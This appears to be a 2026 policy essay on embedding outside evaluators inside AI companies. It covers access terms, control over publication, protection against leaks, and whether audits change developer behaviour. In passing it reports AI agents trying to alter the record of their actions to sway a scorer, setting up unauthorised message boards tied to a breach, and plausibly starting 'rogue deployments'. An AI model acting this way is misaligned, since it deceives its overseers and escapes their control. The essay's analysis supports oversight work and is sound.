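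Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo markets itself as the kind of evaluator it recommends, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the case supports starting audits before release.

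Internal records can also be unreliable. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, because they thought the scorer would read it. The investigators could see what the agents were planning because the agents did not try to disguise their written reasoning, but a future model might. METR has since argued that developers should protect their tools for observing AI agents as carefully as other critical security systems. Until they do, even an auditor with complete access to a developer's logs could read a partly false account.

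### The promise of employee-like access

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

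| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Employee-like access; METR publishes its results |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward; monitoring | METR sets priorities within that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people; two public reports |
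| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | No published results on models in internal use only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. In a footnote cited by Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure similar to that of an employee studying the same questions.

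In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. Assessors can also ask to speak to staff whom OpenAI has not already approved.

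Internal messages could show whether managers knew about a problem when they approved a release, which is direct evidence of how careful they were. Prat's argument is a reason to delay auditors' access to these messages, but not to refuse it permanently.

Talking to staff is useful because documents leave things out. Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents are no more use than none if the auditor cannot ask people about them. That is an exaggeration, given what the investigators learned from transcripts, but they still needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled the datasets. thezvi quotes a term that limits the value of such conversations by allowing Apollo Research to publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned a skipped test that nobody had written down, Apollo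 might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

Employees also have to feel safe talking to auditors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Whichever side is right, staff who have heard about the dismissals may tell an auditor less.

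Closeness to a company can also make an evaluator less critical. Chiodo warns that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with employees become their friends. The nuclear regulator rotates its resident inspectors for that reason. Financial ties are another concern. An article in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

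The pledges have produced real access within about two months, faster than any of the laws. But a company can later decide what its voluntary promise meant. Two chief executives promised much the same thing in September, and by late November evaluators at their companies had very different rights.

### Who decides what the public reads

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with control their own conclusions and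 what they publish. For new evaluators, it reserves the right to approve reports. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text.

The contracts mostly let developers withhold evidence rather than conclusions. After the Hugging Face breach, the investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim quotations in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They also stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text noted it. Such a statement lets readers judge how far to trust a redacted report without revealing the developer's secrets.

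A ban on publishing anything about a whole subject does more damage. Transluce cannot publish what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the Hugging Face attack mainly involved such a model. It will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the terms it has published don't mention a regulator.

Some delay before publication is reasonable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay would keep attackers from learning of a weakness before it is fixed. A columnist in the Financial Express suggests that an independent security expert, rather than the developer, should decide what to withhold, and that the public version should record the reasons and any serious disagreement. This would address the fear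 of leaks without letting a company hide embarrassing findings, though it would matter less to a regulator that received the full report.

### Deep access without leaks

The simplest protection is to bring the auditor to the information. The METR and Redwood investigators worked at OpenAI's offices, and Transluce's staff will use computers that OpenAI provides. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for datasets and OpenAI's staff retrieved them. They held the 1.2 million entries that looked like messages, and an OpenAI researcher helped them examine a further 18.8 million, which they did not receive, to confirm that agents had not been using those to communicate. Relying on the developer's staff in this way works when the developer is honest, but an auditor looking for concealment would need to run the search itself.

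Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also propose having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. A regulator could receive such a summary without holding the secrets behind it. But AI summaries can mislead. In the Hugging Face investigation, the AI analysts left out important facts and described malicious behaviour too charitably. An official who relies on summaries should at least be able to compare a random sample with the originals.

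Other protections would make the audit worse. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work, which would discourage staff from confiding in the evaluators. They have also discussed barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. That would reduce the risk of leaks to rivals, but there are few qualified evaluators, and one who has seen several companies can better judge whether a safeguard is unusually weak. A waiting period before an evaluator changes companies would be less restrictive.

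Evaluators need good security of their own. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. There is therefore a strong case for keeping model weights and raw transcripts on the developer's premises, particularly as doing so has not prevented useful investigations so far.

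### Comparing developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest thing to a comparative audit. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information for the report. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their developer's permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become harder to shut down as agents improved, and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

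That conclusion covers all four companies together. METR also wrote a private report for each one. It says the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. A regulator with all four private reports could probably compare the companies in ways the public cannot. The work shows that one team can examine several competitors in the same period, as screening requires.

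Most of the other findings concern a model or a common training method. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up unauthorised message boards, and point to an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. If several developers have the same fault, finding it does little to show which of them is riskiest. Their responses would be more informative, but the investigators' agreement with OpenAI kept them from studying its response.

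Tests of monitoring systems come closer to measuring the developer itself, since each company builds and maintains its own. But METR tested only some of Anthropic's monitoring, so a longer list of vulnerabilities at OpenAI would not prove that OpenAI's monitoring was worse. To compare companies, a regulator would need auditors to try the same attacks for the same number of weeks at each one. The current contracts make that difficult because they differ in the time and access they give evaluators and in what they ask them to study. Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, which should at least help readers see when two audits are not comparable.

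### Findings without the power to act

The evidence that audits make developers more careful is weaker. The repairs that followed government testing show that information can help a developer that wants to fix a fault. They don't show how a developer behaves when it would lose months of sales by making the repair. There is also no clear evidence that scrutiny has led developers to test less. OpenAI narrowed METR's proposed assessment in November, but it might have done so to protect secrets, to save staff time or to avoid bad news.

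Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new assessments may have little effect if their findings barely influence development decisions. The terms that Transluce published for its OpenAI pilot do not oblige OpenAI to fix a fault or delay a model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, makes the same objection to outside testing in general. Broadband Breakfast reports that she points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. A paper she co-wrote in September warns that companies may capture their auditors or use audit rules to keep out competitors. It adds that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights.

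A developer may fix a fault to protect itself, so findings alone can matter, and Bogen's objection goes too far if it implies otherwise. The objection is most convincing for costly fixes, which are also the ones a regulator would most want to secure.

ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The threat of damages could make OpenAI more careful, but it could also make its lawyers more cautious about what staff write down and what they confirm to Apollo Research, as companies' lawyers have been after cyberattacks. Apollo may report when OpenAI refuses to confirm an employee's account, so Apollo's two reports could provide some of the first direct evidence of whether legal risk makes an AI developer less open with its auditors.
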